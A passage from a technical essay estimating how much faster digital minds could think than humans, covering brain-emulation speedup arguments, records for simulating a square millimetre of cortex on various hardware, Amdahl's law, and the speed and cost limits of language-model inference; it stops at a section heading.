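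The last row is unfair to Hanson, because he meant his 10,000 cycles to cover an entire firing. Dividing them among 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds gives 50 cycles per step. Whether 50 is enough depends on the model of the neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce an impulse, take about 1,200 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, according to figures that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. At four cycles per operation, the 120 operations in each step would take 480 cycles if done one after another.

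Many of these operations can run at the same time, because the sodium and potassium channels respond to the same voltage and can be updated separately. But adding up 10,000 inputs in 14 rounds already takes 56 cycles, so a few hundred serial cycles per step looks more realistic than 50. At 3 GHz, 300 cycles per step would give a 1,000× speedup, before any delays for memory or messages.

### A thousand flips per impulse

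Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain it further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement. Even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times per second, or once every 10 milliseconds. A transistor can switch at least once per nanosecond, so a thousand flips in a row take one microsecond. A digital mind that needed a thousand serial flips for each neural impulse would still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

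Yudkowsky and Soares first imagine a simple machine in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but they doubt it could do what a brain does, because real impulses rise and fall at different rates and a machine with fixed wiring couldn't learn. So they allow hundreds of transistors to represent one neuron's firing, and suppose that these must switch a thousand times in sequence, as if 999 influences along the impulse's path each altered its strength.

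The calculation covers only passing on an impulse, not deciding whether to fire, which is most of what a neuron computes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and write that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors the decision would take. They would be surprised if a circuit hard-wired as much as possible needed well over a thousand flips in series to make it. If the decision added another thousand flips to the calculation, the speedup would halve to 5,000×.

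The assumed switching rate of one flip per nanosecond is conservative. At 12.5 picoseconds per flip, a thousand flips in sequence would take 12.5 nanoseconds, and the speedup would be 800,000×. The assumed time step is weaker. If a neuron's firing depends on events 0.1 milliseconds apart, the emulation needs a hundred steps between impulses. With a thousand flips per step, the speedup would be 100× at one nanosecond per flip, or 8,000× at 12.5 picoseconds. The estimate also omits the time signals take to travel between parts of the emulation. A signal travels less than two metres along a wire in 12.5 nanoseconds, and the hardware for a whole-brain emulation may not fit within that distance.

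### The case against clock speeds

Erdil (2024) makes the opposing case in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He argues that a clock tick doesn't correspond to any useful computation, and uses language models as his example. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results.

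Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Fetching a number from its nearest cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next cache takes 200 to 350. With other overheads, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in a row per layer, so

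200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

for each token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. The chip ticks 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds. The result is 50 tokens per second, which Erdil considers not far from human reading speed.

He prefers to compare throughput. By his estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about as many as one of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. That would be enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that such models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could handle far more tasks at once.

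Erdil is right that the clock rate alone is a poor guide to the speed of thought. But his figure of 20 milliseconds per token is for an operator who wants to use the chip efficiently, and a single train of thought could go faster. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the 200 multiplications for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, though most of the hardware would be idle. Specialised chips have since gone well beyond the 50 tokens per second that Erdil's figure implies.

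One reader pointed out that multiplying two N × N matrices requires only about log N operations in sequence. For N = 10,000, these are one multiplication and 14 rounds of addition. Two hundred such matrix multiplications require 3,000 serial operations, which at four clock cycles each would take an A100 under 10 microseconds. Moving data, overheads and sharing a limited number of multipliers therefore account for nearly all of Erdil's 20 milliseconds.

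Another reader, an AI chip engineer, proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier, so that none would be shared. By his count, a model with 175 billion connections would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. He allowed ten clock cycles per layer and compared each layer with one millisecond of brain activity. A millionfold speedup would then require a 10 GHz clock, or a 6.25 GHz clock if fast optical cables saved time elsewhere. No processor on sale runs at either speed. He also allowed for only one metre of cable, which seems far too little for so much silicon.

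Erdil replied that the distances would cancel much of the gain. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, a single chip would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit a shared clock to about 300 kilohertz. The engineer said he would use thousands of smaller chips with their own clocks. That keeps the cycle time short, but signals still have to cross the machine, so the delay is counted in the formula's message term instead. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.

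A third reader defended the comparison of clock speeds as a rough guide to power density, the heat produced per unit of volume. He put a processor at 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain at 0.01, and inferred that silicon could do the brain's work several orders of magnitude faster. His estimate leaves out the heat sink, which is much bigger than the chip, and would also overstate the gain if silicon used more energy than a neuron for the same work.

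Others abandoned the ratio and defended the smaller claim that future AI systems will do most mental work 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil thought this might well prove true, but that the cause would be better software or more computing power. He also argued that speed means little without quality. By his count, a model producing 50 tokens per second writes about 20 times faster than a person types. Yet GPT-3.5 wrote faster than the more capable GPT-4, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than either.

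A fair comparison therefore needs a task that the person and the machine do equally well. According to Erdil, chess programs on home computers in 1997 could match the best players only with orders of magnitude more time per move, so their speedup at that level of play was far below 1. Another reader doubted that extra time would have helped the programs that much, because people searched more selectively and the computers had little memory.

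### The detail an emulation needs

For a copied brain, the length of the time step depends on which biological processes the model has to follow. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail and estimate the number of steps per second for most of them. If every step takes 1,000 serial cycles at 3 GHz, with no delays, the speedups are:

| What the emulation follows | Simulated time per step | Speedup |
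|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10 ms | 30,000× |
| Individual impulses and synapses | 1 ms | 3,000× |
| Ion channels, cell chemistry and proteins | 0.1 ms | 300× |
| Positions of protein complexes in the cell | 1 µs | 3× |
| Individual molecules | 10⁻¹⁵ s | 3 × 10⁻⁹× |

At the last level, one second of thought would take about ten years.

A more detailed emulation doesn't always need shorter time steps. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, going from ion channels to the states of individual protein complexes multiplies the arithmetic by 100,000 but leaves the step at 0.1 milliseconds. With enough processors, the more detailed emulation could in principle run just as fast, although it would cost far more and its messages would have further to travel. A program can also use longer steps for slow processes such as gene activity, which changes over minutes to hours, than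 for membrane voltage.

Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. To capture the timing of impulses fully, Sandberg and Bostrom think a simulation's time step should be shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, and following single channels or enzymes would require steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter than that. Short steps also help keep the calculation accurate, because the voltage changes abruptly during an impulse and long steps can cause large errors.

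In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, participants favoured levels of detail from individual impulses to cell chemistry, which require time steps of 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought an emulation might have to follow protein complexes, at least at first. Early emulations could therefore be slower than later ones built after researchers had learned which details to leave out.

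Leaving out detail works only if the small, fast processes affect the larger ones through their average behaviour. This is true of computers, so a program that imitates an old computer can follow its bits and ignore the currents in its wires. It is not true of turbulent fluids, because small eddies keep altering the large ones. If brains resembled turbulence at every scale, emulating them would be infeasible.

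Simplified models of single neurons give some reason for optimism. One by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces 21 known features of neural firing with 13 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, whereas the Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduce 19 features and need 1,200 operations. But imitating one cell's firing patterns is much easier than preserving a person's memories and skills.

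The question was still open in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues list several features whose importance is poorly understood, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical connections between neurons, and chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits. They propose to settle the question in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies by recording neural activity and mapping the wiring and molecules in the same animals. Researchers could then add a feature to the emulation, or remove one, and check whether it still behaved like the animal. If models with 1-millisecond steps did as well on these tests as models with 0.1-millisecond steps, the possible speedup would rise tenfold for the same number of cycles per step.

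### Minds that are not copies

A digital mind that isn't copied from a brain doesn't need to simulate ion channels. In the best case, one layer of an artificial network could do what a layer of neurons does in 5 to 20 milliseconds. With 10,000 inputs per unit, the multiplication and 14 rounds of addition would take about 20 nanoseconds at 3 GHz, a speedup of 250,000× to 1,000,000× before delays. An ordinary clock speed could therefore come close to Hanson's figure if one artificial layer did the work of one neural step.

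Real neurons may do more than that. Sandberg and Bostrom describe evidence that the branches of a single neuron can act as small networks, in which case matching one neuron might take several layers.

An artificial mind may also need more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. As one reader of Erdil's post noted, a machine with faster basic operations can use a worse method and still finish in the same time. If its operations are ten times faster, it can take ten times as many steps. Language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A chain of 10,000 tokens, at 200 matrix multiplications per token, requires two million multiplications in a row. A person who thinks for ten minutes takes only 120,000 neural steps. At Erdil's 20 milliseconds per token, the model would finish in 200 seconds. If its answer were as good as the person's, its speedup on that problem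 would be 3×.

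## How fast brain simulations run and what holds them back

The fastest simulation of a patch of cortex with its full set of connections runs at 22.7 times real time. A few hundred serial cycles per step would allow about 1,000 times real time at 3 GHz, even with much more complex neurons than this simulation uses. Most of the gap comes from dividing the tissue among thousands of processors, which have to look up synapses in memory and exchange impulses at every step.

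### Dividing a brain among processors

A program that simulates a large network divides the neurons and synapses among many processors, then repeats a cycle of steps. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into four phases. In the update phase, each processor advances the voltages of its own neurons and records which ones fire. In the collocate phase, the processors pack the ID numbers of those neurons into compact lists, and in the communicate phase they exchange the lists. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up the synapses leading from the neurons on the lists it received. It adds the strength of each synapse to the receiving neuron's future input, in the slot for the time the impulse is due to arrive.

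The shortest delay between any two neurons limits how many steps the processors can complete between exchanges. If it is 1 millisecond, each processor can calculate ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds on its own, but in an eleventh it might miss an impulse that should already have arrived. If it is 0.1 milliseconds, the processors have to exchange lists after every step. In a program that synchronises all its processors together, a single synapse with a delay that short forces an exchange after every step, even if all the other delays are ten times longer.

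Each exchange takes a minimum time, however few neurons have fired. The message delay in the speedup formula therefore sets a ceiling of its own:

highest speedup = shortest synaptic delay ÷ time per exchange

If an exchange takes 1 microsecond, the ceiling is 1,000× for a delay of 1 millisecond and 100× for a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Adding processors doesn't raise the ceiling and may lower it, because exchanges among more processors usually take longer.

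### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that any part of a task that can't be divided limits the benefit of adding processors. Végh (2019), in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, writes the rule with α for the fraction of the work that can be divided and k for the number of processors. Together they finish the task

1 ÷ ((1 − α) + α/k)

times sooner than one processor would. This gain compares many processors with one, so it isn't the same as speedup over a human brain.

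For example, suppose one processor needs 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, a speedup of 0.01×, and 99.9% of the work can be divided. The results are:

| Processors | Gain over one processor | Speedup | Gain per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01× | 100% |
| 100 | 91 | 0.91× | 91% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5.0× | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9.1× | 9% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 10× | 0% |

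Going from 1,000 processors to 10,000 less than doubles the simulation's speed. The 0.1% of the work that can't be split among processors takes a tenth of a second for each simulated second, so the simulation can never run faster than 10 times real time.

Végh argues that the indivisible part of a task, as Amdahl meant it, includes all the time that processors spend waiting for messages, memory or each other. People often take it to mean only certain instructions in the program. Végh also notes that the indivisible fraction can depend on the number of processors. If it grows quickly enough, adding processors makes the task take longer, which can't happen in the simple formula.

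### One square millimetre of cortex

The standard test for brain simulators is a model that the neuroscientists Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents all 77,169 neurons under 1 square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 300 million synapses. Each neuron receives input through 3,880 synapses on average. Earlier models left out some connections to save memory, and nobody could be sure how that changed the activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this model removed that doubt and started a competition to run it faster.

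The model uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each one adds up its inputs while some of the charge leaks away, then fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. Simulating one neuron this way takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, compared with about 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, according to figures that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. The strengths of the synapses are fixed, so the model can't learn. A simulation counts as valid only if it matches the firing rates, irregularity and correlations of a reference run.

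Simulators usually report a real-time factor, which is clock time divided by simulated biological time, so that 0.05 means 20×. Converted to speedups, the main results are:

| Year | Hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05× |
| 2018 | 24 Intel server processors | 0.41× |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 | 0.54× |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1× |
| 2021 | One Nvidia Titan RTX | 1.4× |
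| 2022 | Four AMD server processors | 1.9× |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000 | 4× |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 | 3.7× |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 20× |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7× |

The University of Manchester designed SpiNNaker, a machine with many small, low-power processor cores, to simulate neurons in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. The cortical model needed steps of 0.1 milliseconds for accurate results, and the first team to try it had to run it twenty times slower than real time. A year later another team reached real time on the same kind of chip, with cores running at only 200 megahertz. They achieved the twentyfold gain entirely by organising the work better. They spread the processing of impulses over more cores and chose starting voltages that didn't make too many neurons fire at once in the first step.

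The IBM and neuroAIx machines use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The IBM team's program generated the synapses with random-number generators and regenerated the same ones whenever it needed them, instead of storing them. This passes the test because the model's connections are random, but it wouldn't work for a particular person's brain, whose memories presumably depend on which synapses are strong. It also leaves nowhere to store the changes that learning makes to synapses.

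The neuroAIx team at RWTH Aachen University stored the synapses and focused on reducing delays. Their 35 FPGAs fetch synapse data in advance, and extra links between distant chips reduce the number of stops a message makes. Senk and colleagues note that conventional server processors took longer just to exchange messages than neuroAIx took for the whole simulation.

FPGAs alone don't guarantee this result. In *NeuroRing*, Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) ran the full model at 1.2× on two FPGA cards. They connected the cores in a ring, where each core passes on messages meant for others. They reported that communication and synchronisation can take up most of the running time in networks like this.

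### Four chips and eight chips

Schöfmann and colleagues set the current record in 2026, using Graphcore chips designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own memory, which it can read in six clock cycles. Four chips could hold the whole model, at about 13 neurons per core, so no core had to fetch data from slower memory outside the chips. The simulation ran at 22.7 times real time, fast enough to cover a day of brain activity in about an hour. This excludes about two minutes of preparation.

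The speed record had risen by only about 10% in three years, but the Graphcore system is easier to reprogram than the FPGAs because a change to the neuron model compiles in seconds.

At 22.7×, each step of 0.1 milliseconds takes 4.4 microseconds. The chips run at 1.85 GHz, so each step takes

0.1 ms ÷ 22.7 × 1.85 GHz ≈ 8,150 clock cycles.

That is 27 times the 300 serial cycles of the earlier estimate, for a simpler neuron.

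Updating the neurons takes the smallest share of this time. Delivering impulses takes the largest, partly because each one changes a different place in memory, so the chip can't process them in batches. With an average firing rate of 3.2 impulses per second, only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in a given step, and their impulses reach some 96,000 synapses. The four chips can run 35,328 threads, or separate streams of instructions, so each thread has fewer than three active synapses on average. But Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the busiest thread has about 18, and all the cores have to wait for it before they can go on.

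The team also tried eight chips, which halved the number of neurons per core but slowed the simulation from 22.7× real time on four chips to 15.6× at best. Each simulated second took 0.51 chip-seconds on eight chips, about 2.9 times the 0.18 it took on four. Updating the neurons was already quick, so dividing them further saved little time, and the impulses now had further to travel. The waiting time that Végh counts as indivisible grew by more than the divisible work shrank.

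In these tests, the program ran this model fastest on the smallest number of chips that could hold the tissue. Robin Hanson's claim that cost stays proportional to speed up to a millionfold fails here at around 20×, though he had purpose-built hardware in mind. A model with more calculation per neuron might still run faster on eight chips, because a larger share of its work could be divided among them.

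### The 100× goal

Researchers want to run brain simulations at 100 times real time, so that a day of brain activity would take less than 15 minutes to simulate. Learning and development take hours or days, and the result of one simulation often determines what a researcher tries next, so running many simulations side by side doesn't help much.

Each step of 0.1 milliseconds would then have to finish in 1 microsecond, or 1,850 cycles on the Graphcore chips. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern network of the kind that links servers, and 5 microseconds to cross an older one. Sending a message would therefore take up half of the step on the modern network and last longer than the whole step on the older one.

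A single graphics processor (GPU) avoids network delays but has a delay of its own. A GPU runs a program as a series of short routines, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds, measured on an older Nvidia machine. One leading simulator starts four routines per step, which adds at least 10 microseconds to each step. This limits the speedup to about 10×, even if the calculations take no time.

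Senk and colleagues still consider 100× plausible on purpose-built hardware. They found that the speed of ordinary processors and GPUs on this test had risen roughly with the square of the reduction in transistor size, as expected if a chip's transistor count determines how much it can do at once. The neuroAIx machine, which uses FPGAs, reached 20× with 28-nanometre technology. If the same rule held for FPGAs, they would need transistors about 2.2 times smaller to run five times faster and reach 100×, and manufacturers have been making those for years. Senk and colleagues expect even 10× to be difficult on ordinary processors and GPUs without better algorithms.

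The projection depends on using all the extra transistors at the same time. The result with eight Graphcore chips shows how this can fail, although putting more cores on one chip keeps distances shorter than adding chips does. The projection also assumes that power per unit of area stays constant as transistors shrink, which hasn't been true since the mid-2000s. Finally, it applies to a model that doesn't learn, although learning is the main reason for wanting 100×. Letting the synapses change would add work to every step.

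### Neurons built as circuits

BrainScaleS, a machine from Heidelberg University, runs 10,000 times faster than the brain, so a second of brain activity takes 0.1 milliseconds. It gives each neuron its own analog circuit instead of calculating the neuron's voltage step by step. In the circuit, a real voltage rises with incoming impulses, leaks away and triggers an impulse at a threshold, as it does across a cell's membrane. The circuit is faster than a cell because it is much smaller and charges more quickly. The first version, BrainScaleS-1, reaches this speed with 180-nanometre technology from around the year 2000, so its speed doesn't depend on small transistors.

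The difficulty is fitting in enough connections. BrainScaleS-1 uses an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into separate chips. The wafer has 196,000 neuron circuits but only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the cortical model needs. To give a neuron more inputs, engineers have to join several circuits, which leaves fewer neurons. In 2025, a team ran a reduced version of the model on the wafer and also changed how its synapses act on the neurons, so Senk and colleagues leave it out of their comparison.

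The newer BrainScaleS-2 has 256 synapses per neuron circuit and 131,072 per chip. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the cortical model would need more than 2,000 of these chips, which would have to be networked together. At 10,000× speed, a synaptic delay of 0.1 milliseconds lasts only 10 nanoseconds. A message that took 0.5 microseconds to cross the network would arrive 5 milliseconds late in the model's time, and the analog circuits can't pause until it arrives. Engineers could use slow links for connections whose biological delay is at least that long, but most connections within a patch of cortex have shorter delays.

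Copying a human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take over two million wafers like BrainScaleS-1's. The 10,000× result shows that physical copies of simple neurons can run this fast in small, sparsely connected networks, but it is little evidence about whether a copy of a whole brain could.

### From a fly's brain to a human one

The fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, is the largest with a complete wiring diagram. It has less than twice as many neurons as the cortical model and far fewer synapses, roughly 50 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole-fly model would fit comfortably in the memory of one modern GPU, even with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons divided into five sections each. Models of the whole fly brain already reproduce some known activity of its circuits. A single RTX 4090 runs the cortical model at 3.7 times real time, so it should also run a fly brain made of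 the same simple neurons faster than real time, provided that they don't fire much more often than those in the cortical model.

By the same estimates, a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs and a human brain a very large one, comparable to xAI's 100,000-GPU Colossus cluster. These estimates count arithmetic and memory, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the links between chips may be the actual limit on speed. They conclude that memory capacity and communication, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

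The bottleneck has developed over decades, as the peak arithmetic speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years while their speed at reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and their speed at exchanging data 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to a 59,000-fold increase for arithmetic, 110-fold for reading memory and 29-fold for exchanging data. Simulations of simple neurons benefit little from faster arithmetic because they do only a few operations on each number they fetch.

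Zanichelli and colleagues suggest calculating only when an impulse arrives, instead of updating everything at every step, which could reduce the arithmetic for a whole brain by a couple of orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point system works this way and has more than a billion neurons, but only about 110 synapses each. The programs that hold the speed records already skip the synapses of silent neurons, so they would save less arithmetic, and the change wouldn't shorten the time a message takes.

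Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran the largest brain simulation so far by number of neurons, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. At an average firing rate of 7 impulses per second, simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds (0.015× real time). At 30 impulses per second, it took 118.8 seconds (0.008×). The firing rate rose more than fourfold but the run time less than doubled, so much of the 65 seconds probably went to work that doesn't depend on the number of impulses, such as updating neurons and starting data exchanges between GPUs.

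The team reached even this speed only by using time steps of 1 millisecond and leaving out synaptic delays and learning. They also gave neurons in the cortex an average of 1,000 synapses, where real ones may have 10,000. Within a second of simulated time, the neurons' voltages differed by around 5% from those computed with much shorter steps, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. The model also isn't an emulation, because the program drew the individual connections at random. Scans of one of the researchers, Jianfeng Feng, determined only how many neurons each region had and how strongly the regions were linked.

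The cluster figures in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) show why communication was so difficult. At 7 impulses per second each, 86 billion neurons produce 600 million impulses in every 1-millisecond step. If every computer in the cluster had to receive all of them, at four bytes per impulse, each would receive 2.4 gigabytes per step. The network delivers 25 gigabytes per second to each computer, so this would take almost 0.1 seconds, about 100 times too long for real time. Lu and colleagues avoided most of this traffic by sending impulses in two stages and by placing neurons that communicate a lot on the same GPU. The placement alone cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

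Memory speed also limits these simulations. Each GPU in the cluster has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 16 milliseconds. A program that had to do this for every 1-millisecond step would run at 0.06× real time at most. Keeping all the data on the chip, as Schöfmann and colleagues did, avoids this limit but needs many more chips. A human brain has about as many synapses as 330,000 of their cortical models, which would need about 1.3 million chips at four chips per model.

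If speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, Lu and colleagues would need 65 times as many, or about 910,000, to reach real time. Each would hold about 94,000 neurons, slightly more than the cortical model. A single RTX 4090 already runs that model faster than real time, with seven times as many synapses per neuron as Lu and colleagues used and time steps a tenth as long. The calculations within each chip therefore look manageable. The unsolved problem is getting almost a million chips to exchange impulses a thousand times per second. In December 2025, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* noted that no GPU software had been shown to scale across whole clusters with the accuracy that neuroscientists need.

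### Whether slow axons help

Some people argue that communication between processors won't be such a problem, because axons are slow. If the brain were cut into thousands of small cubes, each simulated by its own processor, signals could enter a cube only through its six faces, so each processor would need messages only from its six neighbours. Signals from further away take many milliseconds to arrive, and the processor could run ahead until then. Adding processors would then increase the speed almost in proportion.

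Signals spread across the cortex at 1 to 1.5 metres per second, so they take at least 6 milliseconds to cover a centimetre. Processors that simulate regions a centimetre apart could therefore exchange impulses once every 6 milliseconds of simulated time. Even with an old network that takes 5 microseconds per message, the limit on simulation speed would be above 1,000 times real time. The interval would be shorter for regions linked by faster fibres, since the processors have to allow for the earliest impulse that could arrive. Longer intervals would also even out the work, because a processor that is unusually busy in one step may have less to do in the next.

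The argument is weaker at the borders between cubes. Two connected neurons on either side of a border may be only micrometres apart, so the delay between them is little more than the synaptic delay of a few tenths of a millisecond. Neighbouring processors therefore have to exchange impulses every few steps, however slow the axons are. Engineers can at least place those processors side by side. If an exchange between adjacent chips took 0.1 microseconds, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds would allow a speedup of up to 1,000×, and cutting the brain into more cubes wouldn't raise that limit.

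Smaller cubes also have more surface for their volume. With a thousand times as many processors, each cube has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface. If the simulation then ran a thousand times faster, each processor would do as many calculations per second as before, but ten times as many signals per second would cross its cube's borders. The links would have to be ten times faster. This is much less demanding than sending every impulse to every processor, but it means that speed can't stay exactly proportional to the number of processors.

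Messages also come from beyond the six neighbours. Lu and colleagues divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks, with about 830,000 neurons in each block of cortex. From brain scans and anatomical data, they estimated that only about two sevenths of a cortical neuron's connections come from its own block. On average, each block was linked to around 170 others, many of them far away. A program could pass these impulses from neighbour to neighbour, as the brain's own fibres do, but the processors in between would then have to carry this extra traffic.

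Neither of the large tests shows how much slow axons could help. The cortical model links neurons at random across its square millimetre, with delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds, so its processors can't run ahead of one another at all. Lu and colleagues left delays out. Their GPUs each held about six million neurons, most of them well inside a block of tissue. With blocks that large, adding processors could plausibly increase speed almost proportionally. The Graphcore chips held about 19,000 neurons each, with connections running everywhere, and doubling the number of chips made the simulation slower.

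## How fast language models run and what extra speed costs

A language model writes text one token at a time. To choose the next token, the program running the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large grids of stored numbers called weights. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

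When a language model writes, each layer has to wait for the one before it, and the first layer can't start on a new token until the last layer has produced the previous one. A model with 80 layers that writes a 1,000-token answer therefore has to run 80,000 layers one after another, however many processors it uses. Reading a question is much easier to do in parallel, because all its tokens are known from the start and each layer can process them at the same time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that chips use three to five times as much of their arithmetic capacity when a model reads as when it writes.

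### The time for one token

Arithmetic usually takes little of the time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each. If several chips share the work, then approximately

time per token = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth + layers × communication delay

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes all the chips together can read per second. The communication delay arises because each chip calculates only part of a layer's result, and the chips have to combine the parts before the next layer can begin.

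The best graphics processors of 2025 read 8 terabytes per second. If such a chip runs a model with 70 billion one-byte weights and must read all of them for each token, each token takes 8.75 milliseconds, and the model writes about 114 tokens per second. Eight chips can each read an eighth of the weights in 1.09 milliseconds. If the model has 80 layers and the chips need 10 microseconds per layer to combine their results, communication adds 0.8 milliseconds, and the model writes about 530 tokens per second. Eight times the hardware therefore makes the model less than five times faster. With the same communication delay, even an unlimited number of chips would reach only 1,250 tokens per second.

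In practice the communication delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil assumes that the chips exchange data four times per layer, and that the time per exchange grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of chips. Beyond a certain point, adding chips therefore makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, he finds that point at 26 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Reading the weights, at two bytes each, then takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and communication takes 2.6. By the same formula, with 52 chips reading would take 0.8 milliseconds but communication would take 4.0, and the speed would fall from 234 tokens per second to 209. The Graphcore simulation of cortex slowed down for much the same reason when it was expanded from four chips to eight.

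| Model | Weights | Highest speed (tokens per second) | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 966 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 234 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 148 | 42 |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 86 | 79 |

These ceilings ignore the several microseconds that Nvidia's software needs to start each exchange. For large models, Erdil's formula for the shortest possible time per token is

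T ≈ 3 × D^(2/3) × R^(1/3)

where R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and D is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time a message takes between neighbouring chips. Doubling the memory bandwidth halves R, which shortens T by only about a fifth. Halving D shortens it by more than a third.

Larger models tend to have more layers as well as more weights per layer, so the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The shortest times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so the largest model had 68 times as many weights as the smallest and took eight times as long. Newer chips have increased speeds only slowly. By Erdil's more detailed calculation, the highest speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, released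 in 2017, to 152 on the H100, released in 2022.

### Sharing chips among users

When a chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are almost always idle. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes of weights, but less than 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Operators use the idle time by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from every user's text. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can serve about 300 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Until then, an extra user adds almost nothing to the cost, so doubling the number of users nearly halves the cost per token.

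Limited network capacity makes the trade-off between speed and cost much steeper, because chips have to exchange intermediate results for every user in a batch. In a simplified calculation with unlimited network capacity, Erdil finds that the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. On real networks, he estimates that with 100 users per chip, the extra data from batching could add 16 microseconds to each exchange. Over 320 exchanges, that adds 5 milliseconds per token, more than the total of 4.3 milliseconds per token in his fastest arrangement for Llama 3 70B.

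Long texts also slow the model down for every user. The program stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a cache, which it reads at every pass so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes and the weights take up 244 gigabytes. With more than about seven such users, the chips therefore spend longer reading caches than weights. Some newer designs have much smaller caches. DeepSeek-V3's, for example, is about a sixth of the size for the same text. Even so, a model that thinks by writing gets slower as its train of thought gets longer.

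In Erdil's full calculation, the cost per token rises steeply near the maximum speed. With H100s at $2 per hour, Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 per million tokens when 58 users share eight chips and each gets 61 tokens per second. The highest speed he finds is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single user. Renting those chips would cost about $220 per million tokens, so the last doubling in speed multiplies the cost by nearly 170. Most of the increase comes from giving up batching. Sharing the 48 chips among a few users would cut the cost per token several times over, with little loss of speed.

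### More than one token per pass

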